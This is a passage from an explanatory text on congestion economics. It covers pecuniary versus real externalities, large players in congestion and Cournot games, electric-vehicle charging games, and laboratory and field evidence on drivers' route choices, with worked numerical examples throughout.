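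Mishan points out that costs rise this way wherever the supply of some input is limited. If every bid-up price justified a tax, almost every market would be taxed. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same objection to economists who treat every effect of a product's popularity on its price as a market failure.

When demand raises the price of shoes, whether that price still measures their cost to society depends on why it rose. If shoes become more expensive because the industry has to employ less skilled shoemakers, the more skilled ones earn rent, and the market price is the right measure of cost. If shoes become more expensive because leather does, the shoemakers gain nothing from the increase, so we have to ask why leather became more expensive. The owners of good tanning sites may be earning more rent. But the tanneries may also be getting in each other's way, for example by polluting the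 river they all use. In that case, both leather and shoes cost society more than their price.

The remedy should then apply to the leather industry. A tax on shoes would reduce demand for leather, but it would give tanneries no reason to keep the river clean and would not apply to makers of leather bags.

When demand raises a price, the buyers' loss is the sellers' gain. The explanation is less familiar when a price falls as more people buy, and we have to find where the saving comes from. If larger demand lowers the price of computers, their makers may lose nothing, because chips have become cheaper. This may be because large factories make chips at a lower cost per unit, or because chip firms learn from each other. Such savings are real, and a competitive market may produce too few chips. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that any subsidy should therefore go to chips, and that computers need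 no further correction once the chip price is right.

Beckmann's function does not measure resource cost in such cases. If larger output makes every chip cheaper to produce, the total cost of n chips is n times the new cost per chip. Total travel time on the ferry was calculated the same way.

### When a higher or lower price does cause waste

The argument that a price change is only a transfer depends on an extra pound doing the same amount of good whoever has it. That condition can fail when people cannot borrow or insure themselves.

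Suppose many small firms each own ten machines, and each machine is worth £100 to its owner. After a bad year the firms have to repay their debts and cannot borrow more, so they have to sell machines to outsiders who have less use for them. If each firm sells s machines on average, the price is 80 − 10s pounds.

| Debt of each firm | Machines each firm sells | Price | Each firm's loss on its sales |
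|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | 2 | £60 | 2 × £40 = £80 |
| £150 | 3 | £50 | 3 × £50 = £150 |

Before the bad year, each firm with a debt of £120 could borrow another £30 for an investment that would bring in £35 more than the repayment. If a firm expects machines to sell for £50, the extra debt would force it to sell another 0.6 of a machine at a loss of £30. This is less than the £35 gain, so the firm borrows. If it expected the others not to borrow, it would expect a price of £60 and a loss of only £20, so it would still borrow.

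But when all the firms borrow, the price falls by £10 and each has to sell a whole extra machine. Each firm's loss on sales rises by £70, twice what it gained from the investment. The outsiders gain only £25 per firm from the lower price, so together they and the firms are £10 worse off for each firm that borrowed. An even worse equilibrium is possible with the larger debt, because selling five machines at £30 would also raise £150.

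The lower price does real harm here because it moves machines to people who make less use of them. If the firms could borrow against the full value of their machines, they would keep them all. Since each firm ignores its own small effect on the price, a limit on borrowing before the bad year could prevent the loss. A tax on selling machines during the crisis would make things worse, because firms would have to sell more to pay their debts.

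Missing insurance can have a similar effect. In 1984 David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz described farmers who cannot insure their harvests. If they sell only in their own region, a poor harvest raises the price, which partly protects their income. Trade with another region steadies the price and so removes this protection. Farmers may then plant less of the risky crop, which can leave both them and consumers worse off.

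Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that such inefficiencies are common when insurance markets are incomplete or people have unequal information. In principle, suitable taxes can then make everyone better off. Choosing those taxes is much harder than calculating a toll for the bridge, because an authority needs to know who lacks credit or insurance and how each price affects them.

### How to classify a new case

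Whether a rising cost is real congestion or a bid-up price depends on what existing users lose when one more person uses the resource. If they lose time, materials or quality and nobody receives what they lose, the cost is real congestion. If they pay a higher price, any part of the increase that becomes income above the seller's cost is a bid-up price. If part of it covers higher costs of the seller, the same test applies to the seller's suppliers. The transfer may still be wasteful if credit or insurance is lacking or a seller has market power.

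Suppose newcomers to a popular city raise the rent of 10,000 flats by £100 a month each. Tenants pay £1 million more a month, and landlords receive it. Because this is a transfer, the higher rents do not justify an efficiency toll on newcomers. Fuller trains and slower streets are real congestion costs and might justify one. If planning rules prevent new building although tenants would pay more than it costs, the city also loses by having too few flats, but a toll on newcomers would not increase the supply.

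The higher rent is a transfer, but it can still do harm. It may move money from poor tenants to rich landlords, which efficiency calculations leave out if they count every pound equally. Few tenants can insure against the increase.

Suppose a port unloads one ship a day and ten ships are always waiting, so each new arrival waits ten days. If a day at anchor costs £20,000 in crew, fuel and lost use of the ship, each ship loses £200,000. Nobody else gains the time the ships lose, so this is a real congestion cost. The port could instead sell bookings for £200,000 each. The same ships would come and bear the same cost, but they could spend the ten days carrying cargo, and the port would have the money.

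The queue of ships at the port may also raise freight rates elsewhere because it leaves fewer ships available. Owners of the other ships then earn economic rent. Shippers bid up this part of the rate, although real congestion at the port caused the shortage.

When a flight is nearly full, one more booking may raise the fare for later passengers. The increase is a transfer from those passengers to the airline, and the seats go to the people willing to pay most for them. If an airline with no competitors keeps seats empty to hold the fare up, it causes waste, because some people would have paid more than it costs to carry them.

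A ride-hailing trip can involve both kinds of cost. When the fare doubles in the rain, part of the increase draws in drivers who would otherwise have stayed home, and the rest is a gain to drivers already working. Neither part needs correcting. But the additional cars also slow everyone else on the street, and the fare doesn't include that delay unless the city charges for it.

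## What happens when a few large firms move the price themselves?

A small pottery can ignore its own effect on the price of clay, but if a firm that buys 20 loads raises the price by 50 pence by buying one more, it also pays 50 pence more for each of the original 20. When the cost of a resource rises with use, large firms therefore use less of it than many small firms would. This reduces waste if the rising cost is delay, but it causes waste if the buyers are bidding up a price.

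### Two large buyers

Suppose two equal firms replace the 100 potteries, and each needs 50 loads. Imported clay still costs £40 a load, and local clay costs 10 + n/2 pounds when the firms buy n loads between them. For a firm that already buys x local loads, one more costs the price of that load plus x/2 pounds on the others. The firm stops buying when this sum reaches the price of imported clay:

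10 + n/2 + x/2 = 40.

Each firm buys half the total, so x = n/2 and n = 40. Local clay then costs only £30, but neither firm wants more because one more load would cost about £30 and add £10 to the bill for the 20 loads the firm already buys. A single buyer would buy 30 loads, and K equal buyers would buy 60K/(K + 1) loads in total.

| Equal buyers | Local loads | Price in pounds, or minutes on the bridge | Total cost if the cost is delay | Resources used if it is a bid-up price |
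|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 60 | 40 | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 3,750 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 3,550 | 3,325 |

If the players are haulage companies and the cost is time on the bridge, concentration helps. If two companies have 50 lorries each, each company counts the delay its lorries cause one another but not the delay they cause the other company. A single company with all 100 lorries counts all the delay, so it chooses the best division without any toll.

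In the clay market, the same restraint wastes resources. Two large buyers pay £400 less in total than the small potteries did, but the sellers lose £500 in rent. The £100 difference is the extra cost of importing 20 loads that local pits could have supplied more cheaply. A tax would increase the waste. A subsidy of £15 a load would bring the two firms back to 60 local loads, and a single buyer would need £30 a load.

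### Firms that split their traffic

Unlike the earlier convoys of ten cars, which had to travel together, these firms can split their traffic. Each haulage company sends 20 lorries over the bridge, which takes 30 minutes, and 30 along the long road, which takes 40. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) describes this as sacrificing some of a player's traffic to improve the overall cost. In the formal model, set out in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015), each player has a fixed demand and may divide it in any proportions among the available strategies.

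Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, found the function that such players minimise when all K of them have the same demand and the same strategies, and costs are rising and convex. On any network, the equilibrium loads minimise

(1/K) × total cost + (1 − 1/K) × Beckmann's function.

With two firms and 40 loads, this is the average of 3,600 and 3,200, which is 3,400, the lowest value for any number of loads. As the number of firms grows, total cost gets less weight and Beckmann's function gets more, so the total cost at the minimum never falls. Cominetti and colleagues therefore conclude that having fewer equal firms never makes the outcome less efficient.

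By the same argument, Beckmann's function never rises as the number of firms grows. In a market like the one for clay, that function is the value of the resources used, so the conclusion reverses there. This matters for the paper's own application, in which freight companies hire ships, planes and trucks from others, and the cost functions combine delays with charges such as landing fees. A lower total may therefore mean that goods arrive sooner, or only that airports earn less.

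The efficiency toll is also lower when players are large. With K equal firms, it is 1 − 1/K times the usual toll, because each firm already counts the delay it causes to its own traffic. With two companies on the bridge, the toll is 7.5 minutes instead of 15.

### When market power backfires

Concentration can increase delay if the players differ. In one example from the 2009 paper, restated here in minutes, 100 commuters and 100 lorries can use a bridge that takes n/5 minutes to cross when n vehicles use it. The commuters have another route that takes 38 minutes, and the lorries have one that takes 56.

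If the lorry drivers choose for themselves, all 100 lorries and 90 commuters use the bridge, and everyone travels for 38 minutes. If one company owns all the lorries, it sends ten of them the long way, because each lorry it removes from the bridge would save its other 90 lorries about 18 minutes in total. But ten more commuters then take the bridge, so the crossing still takes 38 minutes. The lorries now travel for 3,980 minutes in total instead of 3,800.

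The company would do better if its drivers ignored each other. It cannot reach that outcome in equilibrium because it takes the commuters' choices as given, so bringing a lorry back would seem to delay its other lorries too much. The 200 vehicles travel for a total of 7,780 minutes, 1.34 times the lowest possible total of 5,800. This ratio slightly exceeds the limit of 4/3 for a continuum of players with affine costs. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 3/2 with large players who split their traffic.

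Two large firms can also do worse than small drivers. In another of the paper's examples, each firm has its own road, and the two share a third. Each firm puts too much traffic on the shared road because part of the delay there falls on its rival. Total cost rises from 10 to about 10.5.

### Large sellers

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described firms that each decide how much to produce and then sell at whatever price clears the market. Each extra unit lowers the price for every firm. Suppose that two firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, that the price is 130 − Q pounds, where Q is their combined output, and that each unit costs £10 to make. Firm 1 earns

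q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1's profit is highest when 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, and firm 2's is highest when 120 − 2q₂ − q₁ = 0. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 40 units. The price is then £50 and each firm earns £1,600. If each produced 30 units, the price would be £70 and each would earn £1,800, but either could then raise its profit to £2,025 by producing 45 units while the other stayed at 30.

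The clay buyers were playing the same kind of game, in which the gain per unit shrinks as the total grows. Each local load saved its buyer 30 − n/2 pounds compared with imported clay, and each unit here earns its seller 120 − Q pounds. Combined output is therefore 120 units with very many firms, 80 with two and 60 with one, twice the number of local loads in each case.

Monderer and Shapley showed that Cournot competition has an exact potential if demand is linear, even if each firm has its own cost function. For a price of a − bQ, the potential is

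P = a × Q − b × (the sum of all qᵢ²) − b × (the sum of qᵢqⱼ over all pairs of firms) − the firms' total production costs.

In the example, this gives P = 120(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂. If firm 1 raises its output from 30 to 45 while firm 2 stays at 30, P rises by 225, from 4,500 to 4,725. Firm 1's profit also rises by 225. Since the firms maximise profits instead of minimising costs, the equilibrium is where P is highest, at 40 units each.

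The game has an exact potential only because the demand curve is straight. If the price is a function p(Q) with slope p′ and curvature p″, one more unit from firm 2 changes firm 1's gain from expanding by p′ + q₁p″, and one more unit from firm 1 changes firm 2's gain by p′ + q₂p″. An exact potential requires these two effects to be equal at all outputs, so p″ must be zero.

### What are the firms jointly maximising?

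Two competing firms act as if they had agreed to maximise the potential function P, even though P is not their joint profit. Monderer and Shapley asked what P means economically and wrote that they had no answer.

Total surplus is the firms' profit plus the buyers' gain. The buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| Output of each firm | Price | Joint profit | Total surplus | Potential P |
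|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £70 | £3,600 | £5,400 | 4,500 |
| 40 | £50 | £3,200 | £6,400 | 4,800 |
| 60 | £10 | £0 | £7,200 | 3,600 |

When the two firms produce equal amounts, P is the average of joint profit and total surplus. With K equal firms, the weights are 1/K on joint profit and 1 − 1/K on total surplus, as for the haulage companies. If outputs differ, P is total surplus minus half the sum of the squared outputs. The potential is thus a compromise between the interests of a cartel and those of society, though no firm has any reason to care about it.

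P can also be calculated like Rosenthal's function. Suppose firm 2 enters the market first and sells 40 units at a margin of £80, for a profit of £3,200. Firm 1 then enters and sells 40 units at a margin of £40, for a profit of £1,600. P is the sum of these profits, 4,800, and with linear demand it does not depend on which firm enters first.

The answer is simpler with very many small firms, because the weight on joint profit in P falls to zero and P becomes total surplus. Cheung and Lahkar (2018), in *Nonatomic potential games*, study a continuum of firms that can each choose any output, with Cournot competition as their main example. Like Sandholm, they show that such games are limits of games with finitely many players. In the example, the limit is an output of 120 units at a price of £10. The sellers earn nothing and would all gain if they all produced less, so they might call the market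 congested, but buyers gain more from the extra output than the sellers lose.

### Choosing when to charge a car

Electric cars usually stay parked for much longer than they need to charge, so their owners can choose when to draw power. If the price in each hour rises with total demand, the hours are resources and the owners divide their demand among them. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) notes that the same model describes a road, a communication channel or a time slot.

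*Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2013) analyses this game for a very large number of cars. Each car needs a given amount of energy by morning and chooses how much to draw in each hour. The price in each hour depends on the ratio of total demand to generating capacity. Total demand includes demand from homes and businesses that do not respond to the price. In the ideal outcome, called valley-filling, the cars charge during the overnight dip in other demand, so that total demand is the same in every hour when cars are charging.

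Suppose that 1,000 cars need 4 kWh each and can charge in two hours. Other customers draw 5 MW in the first hour and 3 MW in the second, and the price in pence per kWh is twice total demand in MW. Valley-filling brings demand to 6 MW in both hours, so each car draws 1 kWh in the first hour and 3 kWh in the second. The price is then 12p per kWh in both hours, so no small user can gain by changing this plan.

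The equilibrium is difficult to reach. If every car plans to draw 2 kWh in each hour, the predicted prices are 14p and 10p. All the cars then move their charging to the second hour, which makes the first one cheaper, so they all move back. Ma and colleagues prevent these swings by adding a penalty to each car's cost for each hour, equal to δ times the square of the difference between its charging and the average car's in that hour. The table shows the average charge in the first hour, in kWh, for several values of δ.

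| Round | No penalty | δ = 0.5p | δ = 1p | δ = 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |

The electricity company announces a forecast of other demand and of the cars' average charging. Each car sends back its cheapest plan, and the company announces the new average. They repeat these rounds until the plans stop changing, and then charging begins. Each owner keeps control of their car, and the number of rounds does not depend on the number of cars.

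Ma and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if the price is a continuous function of demand. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique, and the procedure is guaranteed to reach it, if the price also rises smoothly and strictly with demand and δ is at least half the steepest slope of the price but less than the gentlest. The slope here is the rise in price per unit of average charging. Such a δ exists only if the steepest slope is less than twice the gentlest, and this condition may fail when demand is close to generating capacity.

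In the example the slope is always 2p, so the condition allows penalties of at least 1p but less than 2p. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a penalty of 2p also works, though more slowly. In simulations based on summer demand in the American Midwest, the procedure converged within a few rounds, even with a penalty slightly below the theorem's minimum. With a much smaller penalty, it kept oscillating.

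If all cars are identical, the penalty is zero at equilibrium and the valley-filling is perfect. If they need different amounts of energy, some must deviate from the average, and the valley-filling is only nearly perfect. A later paper, *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014), presents a procedure that does not need a large penalty. Each round moves the announced average only part of the way towards the cars' replies, much as the Frank–Wolfe method moves only part of the traffic. With a very small penalty, this procedure converged to valley-filling while the original kept cycling.

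### One fleet instead of 1,000 cars

If one company manages all 1,000 cars and minimises their combined bill, it draws 1.5 MWh in the first hour, at 13p, and 2.5 MWh in the second, at 11p. Its bill falls from £480 to £470 because it buys less in the second hour, when it had been buying the most, and so lowers the price in that hour. But the other customers' bill rises from £960 to £980. If the price equals the cost of generating the last unit, the total cost of generation rises from £720 to £725.

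The size of each user determines how much such effects matter. *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) compares the combined bill of cars and other customers at equilibrium with the lowest possible bill. If the price is proportional to demand, the ratio of the two bills approaches 1 as the number of cars grows, even if the cars have different needs, deadlines and charging limits. This also holds if demand in one hour affects the price in another, as when power stations have to plan ahead. The excess cost is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of cars, so multiplying the number of cars by 100 divides this bound by 10.

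For other price curves that are the same in every hour, the ratio is guaranteed to approach 1 only if the price is a constant times a power of demand. These are the prices for which Beckmann's function is a fixed fraction of total cost. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore recommend them to grid operators. They also point out that with a nonlinear price and finitely many cars, the game generally has no exact potential, for the same reason as Cournot competition with curved demand. Ma and colleagues had described charging games as potential games without this qualification.

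The recommendation makes sense if the aim is a low electricity bill. But if prices work as they do for clay, many small users already minimise the cost of generation, and changing the price curve to reduce the bill could increase that cost. *Scalable Electric Vehicle Charging Protocols* (2015) cites a proof that valley-filling, if possible, minimises every convex cost of total demand, so in that case the two aims coincide.

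### Caution, slow prices and shared limits

*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that users can predict total demand exactly. In its model, each car's charging schedule is chosen for the worst pattern of total demand within a set distance of the expected one. A car that draws most of its power in one hour would pay much more if demand in that hour turned out higher than expected, so planning for the worst case spreads charging over more hours.

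In one simulation, 100 cars each needed 9 kWh between 5 p.m. and 10 a.m., and demand rose unexpectedly for two hours at a random time. Moderate caution lowered both the average and the worst cost. With too much caution, the cars charged almost evenly through the night instead of charging most when other demand was lowest.

Caution can lower the bill even when demand is exactly as expected. In a second simulation, the price was constant until 1 a.m. and proportional to the cars' demand from 2 a.m. The two periods correspond to the two roads in Pigou's example, and cars that ignore uncertainty crowd into the later hours. At one level of caution, the cars divided their charging between the periods in a way that minimized the total bill. Feik and colleagues call this coordination through robustness, and it works like a toll on the later hours.

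Prices may also respond to demand with a delay. In *EV Charging in Smart Grids* (2025), the price changes gradually, depending on its current level and average demand, so heavy charging now also makes power more expensive later. An exact equilibrium is hard to calculate for many users, so the paper looks for an approximate one, in which no user can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

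Some of the new models have players that are large from the start. *Optimal Pricing and Charging Strategy Design for Non-cooperative Battery Swapping Stations* (2026) studies competing stations where drivers exchange empty batteries for full ones. The stations set prices, then decide when to recharge the batteries. Each station's best schedule depends on its rivals only through their total charging in each hour. The paper proves that repeated best responses lead to a unique equilibrium.

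*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) shows that when batteries can also return power to the grid, the game has no pure equilibrium under some price schedules. A uniform price always gives one, but only because it makes every feasible plan an equilibrium, including very wasteful ones.

A limit on total power can create many equilibria even when the price rises smoothly. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers electric cars that share a limited supply and pay a price that rises linearly with total demand, and whose owners differ in how much they value a full battery. Suppose two cars each want 10 kWh, only 12 kWh is available, and both owners value the energy far above its price. Any division of the 12 kWh that gives each car between 2 and 10 kWh is an equilibrium, because neither car can take more and neither owner wants less. The price doesn't determine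 whether the cars split the energy equally or one is left almost empty, so the paper looks for a way to select a fair equilibrium.

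## Does observed behaviour match the theory?

In experiments, the average number of people on each route is usually close to equilibrium, but individuals keep switching long after in theory they should have settled. In real cities, most drivers keep to the same route, which is often not the fastest.

### Two roads in a laboratory

The clearest test is in *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007). In each session, 18 people, mostly students in Bonn, each chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n users, the main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road took 12 + 3n. In each round, participants earned 40 minus their travel time, which the researchers converted into money. Participants did not know the formulas, only that the main road was faster if both roads had the same number of users.

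In a pure equilibrium, 12 people use the main road and 6 use the side road, and everyone travels for 30 units. Any 6 of the 18 people can take the side road, so there are 18,564 such equilibria. There is also an equilibrium in which each person chooses the main road with probability 0.68.

Selten and colleagues ran 12 sessions. After each round, participants in six of the sessions learned only their own travel time, while those in the other six learned the times on both roads.

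| | Average number on the side road | Typical deviation from the average | Players who switch roads per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Observed, own time only | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
| Observed, both times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |

In every session, the average number of people on the side road was within 0.17 of the pure equilibrium of 6. But the number never settled, even after 200 rounds, and often four or eight people used the side road instead of six. The side road takes 24 units and the main road 34 when four people use the side road, compared with 36 and 26 when eight do.

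These swings add far more travel time than the inefficiency of the equilibrium does. The best division, with 11 people on the main road and 7 on the side road, would reduce the group's total travel time by only 1 unit, from 540 to 539. Given the cost functions, fluctuations of the observed size add about 16 units per round when people learn only their own time, and about 14 when they learn the times on both roads. The extra information helped a little, perhaps partly because people no longer had to try the other road to find out how long it took.

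Random choice does not explain the fluctuations well. The randomised equilibrium predicts fewer people on the side road and 72% more switching than Selten and colleagues observed. About 44% of participants tended to leave a road after a bad result. Another 14% did the opposite, perhaps because they thought a good result would attract a crowd. The rest showed no strong pattern.

In every session, people who switched more often earned less. Switching may not have lowered their earnings, since people who were doing badly had more reason to switch.

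Selten and colleagues reproduced these results with a simple learning model. Each simulated player chooses among four rules: take the main road, take the side road, switch after a bad result, or switch after a good one. The more a player has earned with a rule, the more likely they are to use it again. All the simulated players start out the same, but they come to favour different rules because their early experiences differ. The simulation matched the experiments on six measures, including average load and frequency of switching. But only one of the 12,100 combinations of starting weights the researchers tried matched on all six, so the good fit is partly due to this search.

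### Deciding whether to enter a market

In a market entry game, each player either enters a market, where the return falls as more players enter, or stays out for a fixed payoff. The bridge example has this form. Crossing the bridge instead of taking the long road saves 30 − n/2 minutes when n drivers cross, so it saves time only if fewer than 60 drivers cross. Selten and colleagues describe their game as similar to a market entry game with two markets and no option of staying out.

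The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported an early market-entry experiment in 1988. The players could not communicate, yet the number who entered was close to the market's capacity, a result that Kahneman said looked like magic to a psychologist.

James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale studied the game more systematically in 1995, with groups of 20 players and a capacity that changed from round to round, which players knew before they decided. The number of entrants soon followed the capacity closely, as the equilibrium predicts, but individuals differed considerably in how they decided. In a larger study in 1998, Rapoport and others found that these differences did not diminish with practice.

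Very different individual behaviour can produce the same average number of entrants, so the average alone does not show how individuals behave. Suppose a market has room for 10 of 20 players. If 10 players always enter and the other 10 never do, exactly 10 enter every round. If all 20 toss a coin to decide, the average is also 10, but the number in a given round is typically off by about two.

A correct average does not prove that a group is near equilibrium. In the learning model of Chotibut and colleagues, average loads equal the equilibrium loads exactly even when daily traffic is chaotic. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much loads vary and how often individuals switch strategies.

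### Adding a road that makes everyone slower

Experiments on Braess's paradox are a harder test of the theory, because the equilibrium is worse for everyone than an outcome the players have already experienced. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiments, and *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012) describes the first of them in detail.

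Eighteen players travelled from O to D through either A or B. Each player on road O–A or B–D paid 10 times the number of players using that road, while roads A–D and O–B each cost a fixed 210. In equilibrium, nine players take each route and each pays 300. Adding a free link from A to B then let players take the route O–A–B–D, which uses both of the roads that get congested. In the new equilibrium, all 18 players take this route and each pays 360.

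One group of participants played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and another group played in the reverse order. With the link, average choices moved towards the equilibrium in which everyone uses it, despite what Rapoport and colleagues call "a sharp decline in earnings". The order made no difference.

Players were slow to move to the route with the link, even though, as in the earlier example of the paradox, it has the lowest cost whatever the others choose. The number of players on each route also varied from round to round, and this variation declined very slowly.

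Gisches and Rapoport then tested a larger network with 180 students in ten groups of 18. The network had four routes, and adding two cost-free links created two more. In equilibrium, the links raise each player's cost from 190 to 240. Players earned 290 minus their cost each round, so their equilibrium earnings fall from 100 to 50. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. Half the groups saw everyone's choices and costs after each round, while players in the other groups saw only the traffic and costs on their own route. Average choices converged to equilibrium in both conditions.

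Other experiments found the paradox, though several found weaker support. *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* tested a network where some costs rise with use and others fall because users share them. Without the extra link, nine of ten sessions reached the best equilibrium. With the link, many players switched to the new route, and the average cost per player rose by 37%.

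The evidence from real roads is mostly anecdotal. Gisches and Rapoport mention road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart that failed to bring the expected benefits, and a newspaper article about the closure of 42nd Street in New York. Nobody controlled for other changes in traffic in either case. The experiments show that the Braess paradox can occur when people choose routes in a network that allows it, but not how many real networks allow it.

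### Could daily commuters learn to cooperate?

People who meet every day might do better than the equilibrium of a single day. In the bridge example, the 100 drivers could take turns, so that 30 cross each day and each driver crosses three days in ten. Each driver's trip would average 35.5 minutes instead of 40. A driver who crossed out of turn would gain that day, but the others could respond by returning to the usual equilibrium.

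*Daily Commuting* (Berliant, 2020) shows that threats of this kind can sustain almost any division of traffic, including efficient ones, if drivers care enough about the future and can observe when someone breaks the arrangement. If nobody can observe an individual driver's choices, the only equilibria are those of a single day.

Berliant reports that evening speeds on a major St Louis highway fell in the three months before it closed in January 2008. Drivers who had been cooperating might have stopped doing so as the closure approached, but a seasonal rise in traffic would also have lowered speeds.

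The laboratory results give little support to the idea that drivers cooperate. In the experiments on Braess's paradox, only 18 people played together for dozens of rounds, and many of them could see what the whole group had done. They had a strong shared interest in avoiding the new links but still ended up using them. Cooperation should be even harder among thousands of strangers on real roads.

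### Do drivers take the fastest route?

GPS lets researchers compare the route a driver took with the alternatives. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, followed residents of Minneapolis–St Paul for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not take the quickest route. Tang, Levinson and Cheng cite earlier work in which fewer than 40% of commuters took the quickest route, but 90% took one no more than five minutes slower. Their own study links the choice of longer routes to factors including trip distance, the number of turns and the driver's age.

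Researchers tracked hundreds of drivers in four European cities for several months and reported in The Conversation that most had one favourite route for each regular trip and a few alternatives. About half of the favourites were not the best route, and only a third of all the routes minimised travel time. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, cite studies in which 40% to 60% of travellers took the fastest route.

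The theory fits better than these percentages suggest. In equilibrium, all the routes in use take the same time, so a small random delay decides which is fastest on a given day. If the bridge takes 41 minutes one morning and the long road takes 40, 60 of the 100 drivers are on the slower route, but each loses only a minute. Minutes lost are therefore a better test than the share of drivers on the fastest route. By that test, most drivers in Minneapolis–St Paul did fairly well, though five minutes is a lot on a short trip.

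### Students on their way to school in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) analysed the morning trip from home to school using data from 15,875 students in Singapore. The students carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days.

The students' choices were stable from day to day. About 60% of those with several recorded trips always used the same main means of transport, and about 94% of that group also took the same route each time. But in the experiment by Selten and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants switched roads in every round.

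Monnot and colleagues tested whether these stable choices were also good ones. They compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes and travelled to the same school by the same kind of transport, public or private. They calculated how much longer each student's trip took than the fastest trip in the group. Excluding the fastest students, the median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the average was about 6 minutes, for trips averaging about 29 minutes. About 5% of students were more than 22 minutes slower than the fastest in their group.

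This measure can be too low because it misses faster routes that nobody in the group used. It can also be too high because it counts bad luck, a longer walk to the bus stop or a few minutes' wait as a poor choice. The same student was always the fastest in 113 of the 230 groups that the researchers could observe on at least two days. In a group of two observed on two days, chance alone would produce this half the time, so much of the gap may not reflect a lasting difference between routes.

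The students' habits are consistent with a settled traffic pattern, but they do not prove that it is an equilibrium. People may keep to a route because it is the best one or because they never try another.

### How much time do real networks lose?

The price of anarchy is hard to measure because nobody observes the best possible division of traffic. Monnot and colleagues instead compared recorded trip times with the times Google's directions service gave for the same trips in light traffic. No division of the actual traffic could make the trips faster than that, so the ratio of recorded time to light-traffic time is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The 2022 version of the study, *Routing Games in the Wild*, calls this ratio the Free-flow Index.

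The ratio was 1.34 for all students, 1.18 for public transport users and 1.86 for those who went by car. The overall figure is well below the worst case of 2.15 for costs that rise with the fourth power of traffic, but it includes many train passengers, whom road traffic does not delay. The limit of 1.86 for drivers allows for much more waste.

The theory can narrow this range. A ratio of 1.86 means that congestion accounts for at most about 46% of the time spent in cars. If traffic is in equilibrium and these trips are typical, the formula given earlier for measured delays limits the price of anarchy to about 1.13 with affine costs and about 1.33 with fourth-power costs. Even a planner who assigned every driver to a route could then remove at most a quarter of the delay with affine costs, and at most just over half with fourth-power costs. Singapore also charges drivers to use busy roads,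 so its figures may not apply to cities that don't.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), estimated the ratio itself at between 1.11 and 1.22. Other estimates come from computer models of road networks. Hyejin Youn and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the ratio could reach 1.24 to 1.30 in Boston, New York and London, depending on the amount of traffic. A 2017 study of Santiago, Anaheim and Chicago found only 1.06 to 1.09. Jing Zhang and colleagues estimated an average of about 1.5 for part of the network in eastern Massachusetts, using demand and cost functions inferred from measured speeds.

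These models assume that drivers are in equilibrium and then calculate how much time that equilibrium wastes, so they cannot test the assumption. Their results also depend on the cost functions and demand that researchers put in, so the range from 1.06 to 1.5 reflects differences in method as well as between cities.

An experiment can test more directly whether dividing traffic differently would save time. In a large trial, Google Research had its navigation app steer some drivers onto other routes to spread out traffic, and it reports that coordinating even a small fraction of trips had a measurable effect. This supports the theory's claim that drivers who choose their own routes don't divide traffic as efficiently as possible.

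### Noisy choice

Several explanations could account for why average behaviour matches the theory well but individual choices match it imperfectly. The most common is that people usually choose the lower-cost route but sometimes make mistakes, or have reasons the researcher cannot see. The logit model, which gave the shares at each charging station in an earlier proof, makes the share of travellers on route i proportional to exp(−θCᵢ), where Cᵢ is the cost they perceive and θ measures how strongly they respond to it. If θ is zero, they choose at random, and as θ grows, the result approaches the ordinary equilibrium.

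Noise has a surprisingly small effect on the loads in the bridge example. The table assumes that drivers perceive travel times correctly, and it gives costs in minutes.

| θ | Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Total travel time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 3,750 |
| 0.1 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 3,876 |
| 0.39 | 58.3 | 39.1 | 3,950 |
| 1 | 59.3 | 39.6 | 3,978 |
| No noise | 60 | 40 | 4,000 |

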